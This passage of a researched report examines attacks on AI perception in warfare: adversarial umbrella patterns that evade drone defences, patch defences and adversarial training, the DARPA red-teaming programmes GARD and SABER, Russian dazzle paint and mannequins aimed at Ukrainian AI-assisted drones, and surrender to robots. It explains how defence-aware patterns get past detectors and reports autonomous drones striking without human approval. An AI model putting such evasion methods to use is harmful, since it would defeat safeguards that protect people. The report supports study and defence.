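| The original patterns | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| The redesigned patterns | 2.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES still catches about half of the redesigned patterns, but it raises an alarm more often for an ordinary umbrella. Once someone has opened an umbrella, an alarm is therefore slight evidence against an attack. VisionGuard, the third defence, checks the drone's own flight for odd movements. In a simulation with a single attack sequence, it missed the attack at every setting the team tried, even those that caused a false alarm during normal tracking.

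The pattern designers had a large advantage because they knew how the defences worked. An opponent might get that knowledge by buying or capturing a drone and taking it apart. Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, reports that the team told both manufacturers about the weakness. He also points out that someone followed by a stalker's drone could use the umbrella for protection.

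A rangefinder would be a natural countermeasure, although the team did not test one. If the box and the measured distance both shrink, the person cannot be moving away, and the drone could stop or hand control to its pilot. A minimum distance that the tracking software cannot override would also prevent most crashes.

### Making detectors harder to fool

From the late 2010s to 2024, DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. DARPA's *GARD* explains that most defences stopped only particular attacks, and that the programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack. It produced a public testbed, a software toolbox and a set of photographs of printed patches so that researchers could compare defences under the same conditions.

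According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called the programme's defences state of the art, but that only compares them with other defences and does not show that they are good enough for a weapon.

Some of the tests were also rather artificial. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that one GARD evaluation pasted patches digitally onto images from a driving simulator instead of placing them in the simulated scene. A pasted patch may lack the shadows and glare that would make a real one less effective.

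Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, made a much larger comparison, testing 11 defences on 94,000 images with 13 ways of making patches and 11 detectors. Their main measure was average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding people and penalises false detections. Against patches meant to hide people, undefended detectors averaged 31, and the best three defences raised this to about 76.

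One of those three needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow against an approaching drone. NutNet, which scored highest, was also among the fastest. Its score fell to 56 with the worst combination of patch and detector, and an opponent would look for that combination.

The same researchers photographed 30 printed patches at different distances and angles. The patches became less effective with distance, which helps a weapon that identifies targets from far away. But the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly, which an opponent can often arrange, for example by pointing an umbrella with a patch on it at a drone.

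Defences can also do worse on images unlike those they were trained on. Two of the best three were trained on one collection of street photographs. When *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested them on sharper images, one defence's score for finding patches fell by about half. The other often missed the patch and sometimes mistook the buildings behind pedestrians for a patch.

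Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who design a patch with the defence in mind can get past most defences, though complex models and those with some randomness are harder to defeat. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in physical tests, so an opponent may not need a new pattern for each one.

### Training on deception

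Most of these defences try to find a patch and remove it, but adversarial training changes the detector itself. Developers repeatedly create inputs that fool the model and then train it to handle them correctly. *PBCAT* (2025) applies this approach to physical attacks on object detectors. Adversarial training needs a lot of data and can make a model worse at recognising ordinary scenes.

Both drawbacks matter to an army that has only a few hundred labelled images of a new area. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, propose a less demanding method for this case and test it on detecting cars from above. They black out everything in the training images except the cars, so that the detector cannot rely on the background. They also put patches of random pixels on the cars, so that it learns to recognise a car when part of it looks strange. In a final stage they add the original images back,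 because otherwise the detector might learn to call anything that isn't black a car.

With fewer than 1,000 training images, the detector's confidence on ordinary cars stayed above 0.90 (out of 1). Against patches designed to hide a car, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. Some of these patches were designed with knowledge of the method. The researchers report that the improvement carried over to printed patches.

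These are among the best recent results, but the main tests used a fixed camera, and a moving weapon would see vehicles from many more angles. The threat was also always a single patch on a car's roof. The 0.32 gain in confidence is the largest, and a gain prevents a miss only if it lifts the score above the detector's threshold.

A few methods mathematically guarantee that no patch of a given kind can change the result. According to Wang and colleagues, these have not solved the problem because one fails against several patches or a large one, and another has to run the detector thousands of times on each frame. An opponent who knows the conditions of the guarantee can use a bigger patch.

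### Looking again, and with other sensors

A machine can also try to see past a pattern by changing its viewpoint. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a system that learns to choose further views of an object before classifying it. This is a version of the closer look that Arkin wanted his robots to take. The method works less well when a patch covers the object's most important feature. For example, the system kept classifying a green doll as broccoli when a patch covered its face. It also did worse when the patched object was itself unusual, like a half-eaten apple.

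A second kind of sensor can help here, as it does against decoys. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, favour such cross-checks because adversarial inputs are very hard to detect in isolation. A printed pattern changes the colours in a photograph but not the shape that lidar measures with laser pulses. According to Root, the Marines under the cardboard box were giggling the whole time, so a microphone might have detected them.

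However, the checks have to be independent. VOGUES ran three models on the drone's video, but all three relied on the same camera, so a single redesigned pattern could target them all. Thermal imaging or lidar would be harder, though not impossible, to fool with the same umbrella. Xie and colleagues cite 2021 research that fooled a self-driving car's camera and lidar together.

DARPA is now trying to find out how such attacks work outside the laboratory through a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). On its web page for the programme, *SABER*, DARPA says that the risks to military AI in operation "remain largely unknown". It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI)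 from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that the defence company had won a $3.9 million contract for SABER.

SABER's ground test vehicle has cameras and lidar, and its test drone has an ordinary camera and a thermal one. When a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answered that the red team would have to consider several.

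SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years for SABER, with exercises against ground vehicles first and then drones. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks earlier work focused too much on the model. An opponent can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. A defence that protects only the model doesn't help a drone whose data link the enemy controls, so SABER is a much better test of a weapon than a collection of photographs.

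### What is it, and what does it mean to do?

All these methods protect perception, the machine's ability to identify and locate what is in front of it. The Marines, the turtle, the patches and the umbrella all attacked perception, though the umbrella made a drone misjudge a person's distance rather than identity. When a fighter feigns surrender, a machine that detects a man with raised hands has perceived him correctly. If it makes a mistake, the mistake is about what he intends to do, and a sharper camera or a more robust detector will not necessarily help.

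Armies have long tried to predict intentions with software. In 2005, DARPA ran two experiments in a programme called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID). *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes games of about two hours in a simulated city. Five experienced wargamers controlled 20 small teams of insurgents. The opposing commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles, and received predictions from either the software or a staff of four experts.

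The same commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with the software and once with the staff. The insurgent players did not know which they were facing and could not tell afterwards.

Both sides could see the exact position and movement of every team, so nobody could hide. They could deceive each other only with feints, such as a fake attack meant to draw defenders away from the real one. This made the experiment an unusually clean test of whether the software could infer a team's purpose from its position and movement.

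One part of the software looked for deceptions by weighing what a deception would cost the enemy against what the enemy would gain if it worked, together with the movements it had observed. The paper does not give a formula, but the basic reasoning is easy to write down. If a feint costs C, brings a benefit V when the other side believes it, and has a probability q of being believed, it is worth staging when:

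q × V > C

Suppose drawing the defenders to the north side of a building is worth 10 points to the insurgents. Sending one team to make noise there loses them 2 points, because that team misses the real attack. The feint is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of success. Sending 15 teams loses them 8 points, so that feint needs more than an 80% chance. The software should therefore treat a single noisy team as more likely to be a feint than 15 teams.

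An opponent who understands this reasoning can send more teams to make the feint convincing. That uses more of his forces, so the software gives the defenders some benefit even when it is fooled. But the calculation depends on knowing what the enemy values. Insurgents who mainly wanted to film the defenders running to the wrong side would gain from a feint that made no military sense.

The insurgent players attempted nine feints. The software identified four and the staff identified three. Ownby and Kott call this encouraging but acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. If the software and the staff had each faced nine feints and had the same 39% chance of spotting each one, their scores would still differ by at least one about 81% of the time. The software's score of four out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 14% to 79%.

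The paper also doesn't report how many real attacks the software or the staff mistook for feints. A program that called every attack a feint would have identified all nine feints, but its commander would have lost the building to a real attack.

The software did better at predicting where enemy teams would go, with about half the staff's average error. Commanders using it won 11 of the 18 paired comparisons, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 24% of the time. DARPA planned to withhold most of the information about enemy positions in the next phase, which would have made feints harder to recognise and hiding possible. The results are also more than 20 years old, so they are weak evidence of how well a current AI model would do.

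### Testing intentions by provoking a reaction

RAID's software inferred intentions only by watching movements, while another DARPA project, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), set out to provoke reactions that would reveal them. Root, who later told the story of the Marines, described URSA in Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019). A drone might tell people in a street that soldiers were coming and advise them to go indoors. If someone stayed, it might try a laser on the ground or a popping sound, because fighters and civilians might react differently. Humans would supervise throughout.

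Root's model was the traffic checkpoint, with its series of warnings. Soldiers there may have 15 seconds to decide whether a speeding van is carrying explosives or children. Root would not treat one ignored sign as proof of hostile intent.

Suppose that one driver in 100 is hostile, and that 90% of hostile drivers ignore a given warning but only 30% of harmless ones do. Each ignored warning triples the odds that the driver is hostile. After three ignored warnings, the probability is only 21%. It would take seven to pass the firing threshold of 0.9 used earlier, and the van would probably arrive before that many could be given.

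Even this assumes that each warning gives new evidence. A driver whose brakes have failed will not stop for any of the seven. Root wanted to vary the type of signal because some people are deaf or cannot hear over the noise.

As at any checkpoint, a hostile driver who knows the test can stop at every sign. The test may still be useful, because stopping keeps the van at a distance and gives soldiers time to search it. Asking him to get out and walk away from the van would be a better test, because complying would take away some of his advantage.

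Root was not convinced that URSA would work, and said there was hardly any data on how people react to drones of this kind. He also worried that it would frighten the population. He said that innocent suspects are often the angriest under interrogation, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone that confronted them. If the software counted the rock as a sign of hostile intent, the test would have provoked the act that counted against an innocent person.

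## Painted trucks and mannequins against Ukraine's AI-assisted drones

In 2026, Russian troops tried to deceive Ukrainian drones that use AI to find targets. From late May, photographs showed army trucks painted with black and white stripes. In November, mannequins appeared by the roadside next to mock machine guns. Nobody has published a count of how often either trick worked.

### Strikes on the supply roads

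The disguises were a response to strikes by drones such as the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that dives into its target and explodes. RFE/RL puts its price at about $6,000. For *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, Altman (2026) interviewed an officer of the First Corps Azov, the Ukrainian National Guard unit that says it developed the method. The basic Hornet flies about 50 kilometres, so the unit modified its engine and added Starlink satellite links. The unit began using modified drones in combat in January or February, and by June they could reach targets 250 kilometres away.

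Strikes that far back destroy more supplies. The officer estimates that hitting a car near the front burns about 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker further back carries several tons. Russia also has much more road to protect there.

By early May Azov was patrolling roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front, according to Militarnyi's *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones* (2026). The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that later that month drones from Ukraine's military intelligence service briefly blocked the R-280, the coastal highway from Rostov-on-Don to Crimea. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, counted 361 Ukrainian attacks of all kinds in the first half of 2026 along that highway and its links to Crimea, roads that civilians also use.

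### What the software does and what a person decides

In RFE/RL's description of a typical Hornet attack, the software may mark objects in the drone's video, an operator selects one, and the drone steers itself into it. One person could therefore supervise several drones at once.

The Azov officer said the software can also recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. But he said that under his unit's policy only the operator decides to strike, because the unit does not want to rely on AI too much. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human".

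The two statements are compatible, since the officer was describing what the drone can do and the spokesman was describing what Ukraine allows it to do. Outsiders cannot check the policy from published footage, because a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a person or software chose the target. The officer also said at one point that a person "usually" makes the final decision, which is a weaker assurance than the spokesman's.

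Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, acknowledged in July that Ukraine had used a drone that chose and struck targets in occupied Crimea with no radio link to a pilot. He said Ukraine had not mass-produced it. If his account is accurate, the spokesman's assurance does not cover every Ukrainian drone, though it may still hold for the Hornet.

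Russian military bloggers say that a newer model, the Hornet-2, can identify targets independently, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026). Even if they are right, that doesn't show that the drone decides on its own whether to attack.

### Russia's V2U

The physical evidence for full autonomy is stronger on the Russian side. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. The drone carries an Nvidia computer that searches its camera images for vehicles, infrastructure and people.

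The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained a modem for mobile networks. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved their targets or called them off after launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The missing modem is better evidence than anyone's account of a policy because technicians can check for it, but it does not show how accurately the drone picks its targets.

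CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. CSIS treats this as a collective decision by the drones. But the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been directing the seven.

Human control can also be partial. McAuliffe writes that in July 2026 a different Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. People had chosen the petrol station, and the software chose the exact point to hit.

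### Why stripes might work

UNITED24 Media dates the first reports of a striped truck to 30 May 2026. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described photographs of KamAZ and Ural trucks painted almost all over, including the tyres. Some had straight zebra stripes and others a swirling, leaf-like pattern. Both patterns resemble the dazzle camouflage of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and course.

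The paint on a truck is presumably meant to prevent recognition. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that developers train a classifier on many labelled images, from which it learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with each label. For a Russian army truck, these might include dark green paint and the "Z" symbol. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said stripes push a truck "out of distribution", so that it no longer looks like the training images. The Marines who somersaulted past DARPA's detector exploited the same weakness.

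A person would probably notice a striped truck sooner than a green one. People know that paint does not change what a vehicle is, and they can recognise a truck from its wheels, its cab and its place on a road. The classifier has learned only the features that separated the labels in its training images, and colour may have been an important one. The stripes show no sign of having been designed around the Hornet's software, unlike the patches that researchers optimise against a model.

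Developers also have good reason to keep the categories in a military classifier narrow. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which should not generalize to school buses. But the narrower the category, the less a vehicle has to change to fall outside it.

Striped paint protects a truck better when the operator is watching less closely. Suppose the software marks 90% of ordinary army trucks but only 40% of striped ones, and an operator with one drone spots 80% of the trucks the software misses. Together they find 98% of the ordinary trucks and 88% of the striped ones, so the paint achieves little. If the operator divides his attention among five drones and spots only 16% of the trucks the software misses, they find 92% of the ordinary trucks and 50% of the striped ones. The paint becomes more useful as one person takes on more drones, even if that person still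 authorises every strike.

Newdick also says that the paint probably matters while a drone is searching, not in the final attack. Once an operator has selected a truck, the software only has to follow it. CSIS says that another Russian drone, the Molniya, homes in on a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. Bold stripes could make a truck easier for that kind of software to follow.

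Another limitation is that thermal cameras, which detect heat from the engine and body, may not pick up a pattern that is obvious in daylight. According to the trade publication Defense Express, quoted by SOFX, an operator using one might not even notice the stripes. But in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute says the result will depend on how the drone combines its thermal and daylight cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

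The photographs show that Russian troops painted some trucks, but not how many, or whether the paint saved any of them. One of the Russian bloggers who shared the pictures doubted that the paint would affect modern AI, and said only use in combat would show whether it worked. The Azov officer said on 9 June that no Russian countermeasure was effective yet, but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and the stripes had been public for only ten days.

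Perhaps the best support for the idea comes from the tyres that Russia put on the wings of its bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings in a picture taken from above. She gave no figures, and recognising a parked bomber is a different problem from recognising a moving truck.

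A proper test would compare how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same road in the same weeks. A general fall in strikes would not show whether the stripes worked, because Russia was also hanging nets over roads and posting men with shotguns every 50 metres along the critical ones.

### Repainting and retraining

If the stripes work, Humphreys expects the advantage to be brief. Ukraine would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain its classifier, and Russia could then change the pattern again. There is no video of a new pattern when it first appears, whereas the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article based on reporting by The Telegraph.

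RFE/RL suggests that the swirling pattern may be the first sign of this cycle, but the dates make that unlikely. Newdick had photographs of both patterns by 1 June, two days after the first reports of stripes. That is hardly enough time for Ukraine to collect the images and retrain its software, and then for Russia to notice and repaint its trucks. More likely, different units were trying different designs. Brave1's spokesman did say that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but he would not give details.

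Paint seems to favour Russia because it is cheap, but repeating one pattern on thousands of trucks would soon give Ukraine plenty of pictures to train its drones on. Using the pattern on only a few trucks would keep pictures scarce but leave most trucks unprotected. Russia could avoid this choice by painting every truck differently. Newdick says it is unclear how hard an endless variety of patterns would be to overcome, and he cites Moore's warning that programmers could spend enormous effort on one pattern only for another to replace it.

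Ukraine could, however, train its classifier against many patterns at once. Developers can generate artificial images of trucks in thousands of random colour schemes, so that the classifier learns to rely on shape instead of paint. If this worked well enough, painting trucks in a new pattern would not help Russia. ARMOR used a similar method, putting random patches on cars in its training images.

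The stripes could even become a liability. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so Ukraine could train drones to search for the pattern.

### Passing as civilian traffic

A truck can also escape because the software detects it but classifies it as civilian. Stripes are a poor way to cause this, since ordinary trucks don't have them. A plain commercial truck would work much better, and it could fool the operator as well as the software. Training the classifier to recognise civilian vehicles more accurately would not help, because the truck would look exactly like one.

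There seems to be no well-sourced case of Russian forces disguising military traffic as civilian on these roads, and the nearest evidence is ambiguous. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* reports that the wrecks of at least 30 heavy trucks were visible along the highway from Donetsk to Mariupol, and that motorists had seen 15 more on the road from Rostov to Crimea. The most common targets in the material it examined were fuel tankers, trucks with closed trailers and military trucks. A tanker or closed truck may look the same whether its cargo is military or civilian, and an army that loads shells into an ordinary truck has not necessarily disguised it.

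Azov says its drones' high-resolution video lets operators distinguish military targets from civilian traffic, according to UNITED24 Media. The video may show a vehicle's type and markings, but not what is inside a closed trailer. A unit would need other intelligence to know that. The Azov officer said intelligence staff tell the drone units which types of vehicle and cargo to look for, but would not explain how the staff know.

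Russia's response to the strikes left fewer civilian vehicles for military trucks to blend in with. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Soldiers Join Strike on Russian Logistics* (2026) reports that the occupation authorities in the Kherson region restricted trucks on the R-280 but exempted military transport. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones now reach so deep that Russia closed its main highway* says Russia closed the M-14, which covers much of the same route, to all civilian traffic.

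If one truck in ten on a road is military and a restriction removes 90% of the civilian ones, nine civilian trucks remain for every ten military trucks, so just over half of the trucks are now military. A civilian appearance would then give military trucks much less protection, but it would also give much less to the civilian drivers still on the road.

### Mannequins beside mock machine guns

In early November, Exilenova+, a Ukrainian monitoring channel on Telegram, published video of fake firing positions along roads in occupied territory. UNN reports that the positions imitate the mobile teams Russia uses to shoot down drones, with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pickup trucks. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) says the vehicles no longer run. Exilenova+ also reported mannequins in roadside shelters and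 dugouts.

The video shows three vehicles on a short stretch of road, only one of them with a dummy soldier, according to OBOZ.UA's *Оккупанты устанавливают возле дорог макеты огневых групп*. Some Ukrainian outlets nonetheless described this as a widespread practice.

The stripes are supposed to make a drone overlook a real target, and the mannequins to make it attack an empty one. The mannequins' purpose is an inference, however, by analysts at Exilenova+, who suggested they were probably meant for drones that find and attack targets themselves. Other outlets repeated the suggestion. UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

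Older reports weaken the inference. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, again based on The Telegraph, describes Russian troops already using mannequins against drones with human pilots in October 2024. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London think tank, said then that soldiers often played dead when they saw a drone, so mannequins could make a pilot doubt what he was looking at. In June 2025 Exilenova+ itself said that Russian mannequins were meant to fool operators, according to Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті*. The mannequins of November 2026 might be meant to fool software, people or both. They might also be meant to make a road look better defended than it is.

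If an operator approves each strike, a mannequin has to fool both the software and the operator. Suppose it fools the software 80% of the time and the operator 30% of the time. It would then draw a strike 24% of the time, compared with 80% for a drone that attacks without approval. A thermal camera would help either kind of drone, because an unheated mannequin should look colder than a soldier.

Even so, the trick may well be worth the money. Ground decoys usually have to compete on price with attack drones that cost about $400, but a Hornet costs about 15 times as much, and a broken-down car with a mannequin on it costs very little.

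The War on the Rocks writer saw soldiers react to his fake radio call, but he only proposes that deception would work on classifiers. He suggests that a decoy the software rejects may still use up an analyst's attention or some computing capacity, and he calls this a hypothesis too. He founded a decoy company, Fog Defence, so he has a commercial interest in armies believing that decoys work, which makes his caution more credible.

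### What wider targeting would cost

Ukraine could respond to disguises by making its software less selective. It could lower the score at which the classifier marks a vehicle, train it on a broader category of truck, or treat any heavy vehicle on certain roads as military. Each change would flag more disguised trucks and also more civilian ones.

Suppose that 100 military and 900 civilian trucks use a road each day, and half the military ones have stripes. A lower threshold might change what the software marks as follows:

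| Trucks on the road | Marked at the strict threshold | Marked at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 plain military | 45 | 48 |
| 50 striped military | 20 | 40 |
| 900 civilian | 18 | 90 |

The software marks 23 more military trucks and 72 more civilian ones. If an operator mistakenly approves attacks on 5% of the civilian trucks he has to judge, his mistakes rise from about one a day to between four and five. His error rate would probably rise too, because he has 178 marked trucks to check instead of 83, and so less than half the time for each. If the drones attacked without approval, all 90 civilian trucks would be at risk.

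Training the software on the stripes would be much more precise, but it could also endanger civilians. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace institute, warns in the France 24 article that overly aggressive training on a pattern could make a drone flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Civilians might also copy the stripes. A lorry driver who has to use these roads and has heard that the paint confuses drones has a good reason to try it, and a drone that treated every striped truck as hostile could then kill him.

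Nobody has documented Ukraine widening its targeting in this way, and the casualty figures are not enough to determine whether it has. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified 12 civilians killed and 18 injured in occupied territory in October 2026 (*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026). Statements by Russian authorities add up to at least 90 people killed and 306 injured there. The mission could not verify most of these cases because it has no access to the territory, and its published totals do not separate strikes on roads from other attacks.

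## Surrender to robots, real and feigned

A soldier who wants to surrender to a drone needs whoever is watching through its camera to notice him and understand what he wants, whereas Russian troops striped their trucks so that Ukrainian drones would overlook them. Russian soldiers have surrendered to flying drones since 2022 and, more recently, to armed robots on the ground. People controlled these machines, and there seems to be no documented case of anyone surrendering to a weapon whose firing decisions were automated.

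### Three claims and who vouches for them

On 27 January 2026 DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes combat robots, released a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot with a machine gun. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* describes the footage. The men come out of a badly damaged building, approach the robot one by one with their hands raised, take off their equipment and lie face down. One appears to be covered in blood, and one keeps glancing at the sky, as if watching for a drone. UNIAN, citing Forbes, places the surrender near Lyman in eastern Ukraine.

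Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous. But El Español's *Ucrania cambia las normas de la guerra* (2026) says the prisoners followed instructions from operators in a safe location, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes Ukraine's ground robots in general as remotely operated.

The company that published the video also sells the robot. The company's head of research, Oleg Fedoryshyn, told Business Insider in *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026) that Ukrainian units do not give manufacturers full details of their operations, and that he suspected soldiers were nearby and drones overhead. The video is therefore good evidence that three men surrendered in front of a robot, but much weaker evidence that the robot captured them without help.

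In April, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine had for the first time taken an enemy position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He did not name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he meant an attack north of Kharkiv in December 2025, but the Wall Street Journal's account of that attack mentioned no surrender. A brigade spokesperson said its soldiers found Russian bodies when they went in to secure the position.

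An operation by the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade in the summer of 2025 fits better. Știrile ProTV's *Cu ce va înlocui Ucraina soldații pe câmpul de luptă*, which relays a CNN report, says two Russians surrendered to robots and drones controlled by a pilot kilometres from the front. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the unit, said it took the position without firing a shot. He called the operation the first of its kind in history, a claim the report describes as hard to confirm.

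The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published a different account of a capture by the same brigade that July. Pilots dropped an attack drone into a trench, and a ground robot launched a rocket and then broadcast a message to surrender or die. Seventeen Russians came out, and a drone guided them to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner. The brigade may have carried out two such operations. If there was only one, the accounts differ on both the shooting and the number of prisoners.

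The largest claim concerns Operation Vivaldi, the offensive in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps also used false signatures. On 28 September, the corps announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in the third phase. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, reported for CNN that the corps had dropped armed robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the claims or the corps' video of the prisoners. But some prominent Russian military bloggers demanded answers about the failures that led to the surrenders, so a large surrender probably did take place.

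Hunger and encirclement explain the surrender better than the robots do, although the robots probably helped to cut the Russians off. The corps' chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, told NV in *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that the Russians were surrounded and starving, and that whole units came out with their officers. Ukrainian soldiers were also involved. The video shows them guarding the men, and The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*, a Reuters report, describes infantry advancing after remotely controlled vehicles had attacked.

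These men could surrender because someone was watching and could decide not to shoot. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, describes a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which no one could make that decision. A Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten autonomous quadcopters had flown towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died, and raising their hands would presumably not have saved them. Ukraine's current rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack.

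### "Some metal, and that's all"

A soldier who pretends to surrender can wait until his captors come close and then shoot them or set off a grenade. Ukraine has reported cases of this. Fedoryshyn argues that robots are well suited to taking surrenders because the worst a treacherous prisoner can do to one is "destroy some metal, and that's all".

This is Arkin's argument from self-sacrifice applied to prisoners, and it is a good argument, within limits. If a man's hands drop for a moment, an operator several kilometres away can wait to see what he does next, even if the man is beside the robot. This protects both people who mean to surrender and the Ukrainians who would otherwise have to approach them.

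But the robot may be guarding something. Știrile ProTV reports the Third Army Corps's claim that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days with only light maintenance and a recharge every two days. If a man with raised hands destroyed that robot with a grenade, he would open the road behind it, which would matter more than the loss of the machine. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute doubts that ground robots can hold territory well in any case, and compares them to tanks without infantry.

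The attacker could also try to take the robot intact, since feigning surrender brings him within reach of its weapon and its radio.

The soldiers behind the robot face another danger, because someone has to search the prisoners and lead them away. A man with a grenade under his coat has little reason to use it on a machine when he can lie down as ordered and wait for people to arrive. The robot removes the danger of the first approach, but it protects the soldiers who come later only if it has made the prisoner disarm.

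### Why surrender is hard for a machine to recognise

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, asks in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) whether it is ethical to use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender, and leaves the legal questions to others. He gives two reasons why recognising surrender is difficult.

The first difficulty is perception. Sparrow thinks a machine might identify a soldier fairly easily, for instance by finding a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is harder to detect that the soldier has dropped the weapon, left cover and raised his hands, because the machine must recognise what he is doing as well as what he is. This part of the argument is the most dated, since software that estimates a person's pose from video is now common, although smoke, darkness and deliberately misleading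 patterns still cause problems.

Surrender is also hard to recognise because its signals depend on context. A tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Infantry signals are more varied, and the two sides may not share conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He must also intend the enemy to see this, and to make it so clear that missing it would be unreasonable.

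Sparrow treats feigned surrender as part of the problem of context, because the machine must also determine whether the soldier is sincere. He warns that if it cannot, enemies will signal surrender whenever it threatens them and resume fighting once it leaves. A weapon might detect that a unit started shooting as soon as the weapon broke off its attack. But if the same soldiers raised their hands again the next day, the weapon would have to establish with high confidence before attacking that the first surrender was false and that the soldiers' intentions had not changed, since they might have run out of food overnight.

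Sparrow credits Shane Dunn, an Australian defence scientist, with identifying a further problem with machines that cannot take prisoners. Soldiers could surrender to such a machine sincerely, knowing that nobody would come for them. Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to pick up their weapons and fight again after a reasonable time. This would look like treachery to the other side, which might start to treat every surrender to a machine as false. The Ukrainian units avoid this problem by using drones to lead prisoners to soldiers.

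Sparrow also asks how reliable a machine must be. The standard could be what soldiers actually achieve in battle, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or near perfection. He thinks anyone who judges the rules of war by their results should accept the lowest standard, since a machine that met it would save some lives, while anyone who thinks an attacker owes something to each person who surrenders should require a higher one. Sparrow does not choose between these two views.

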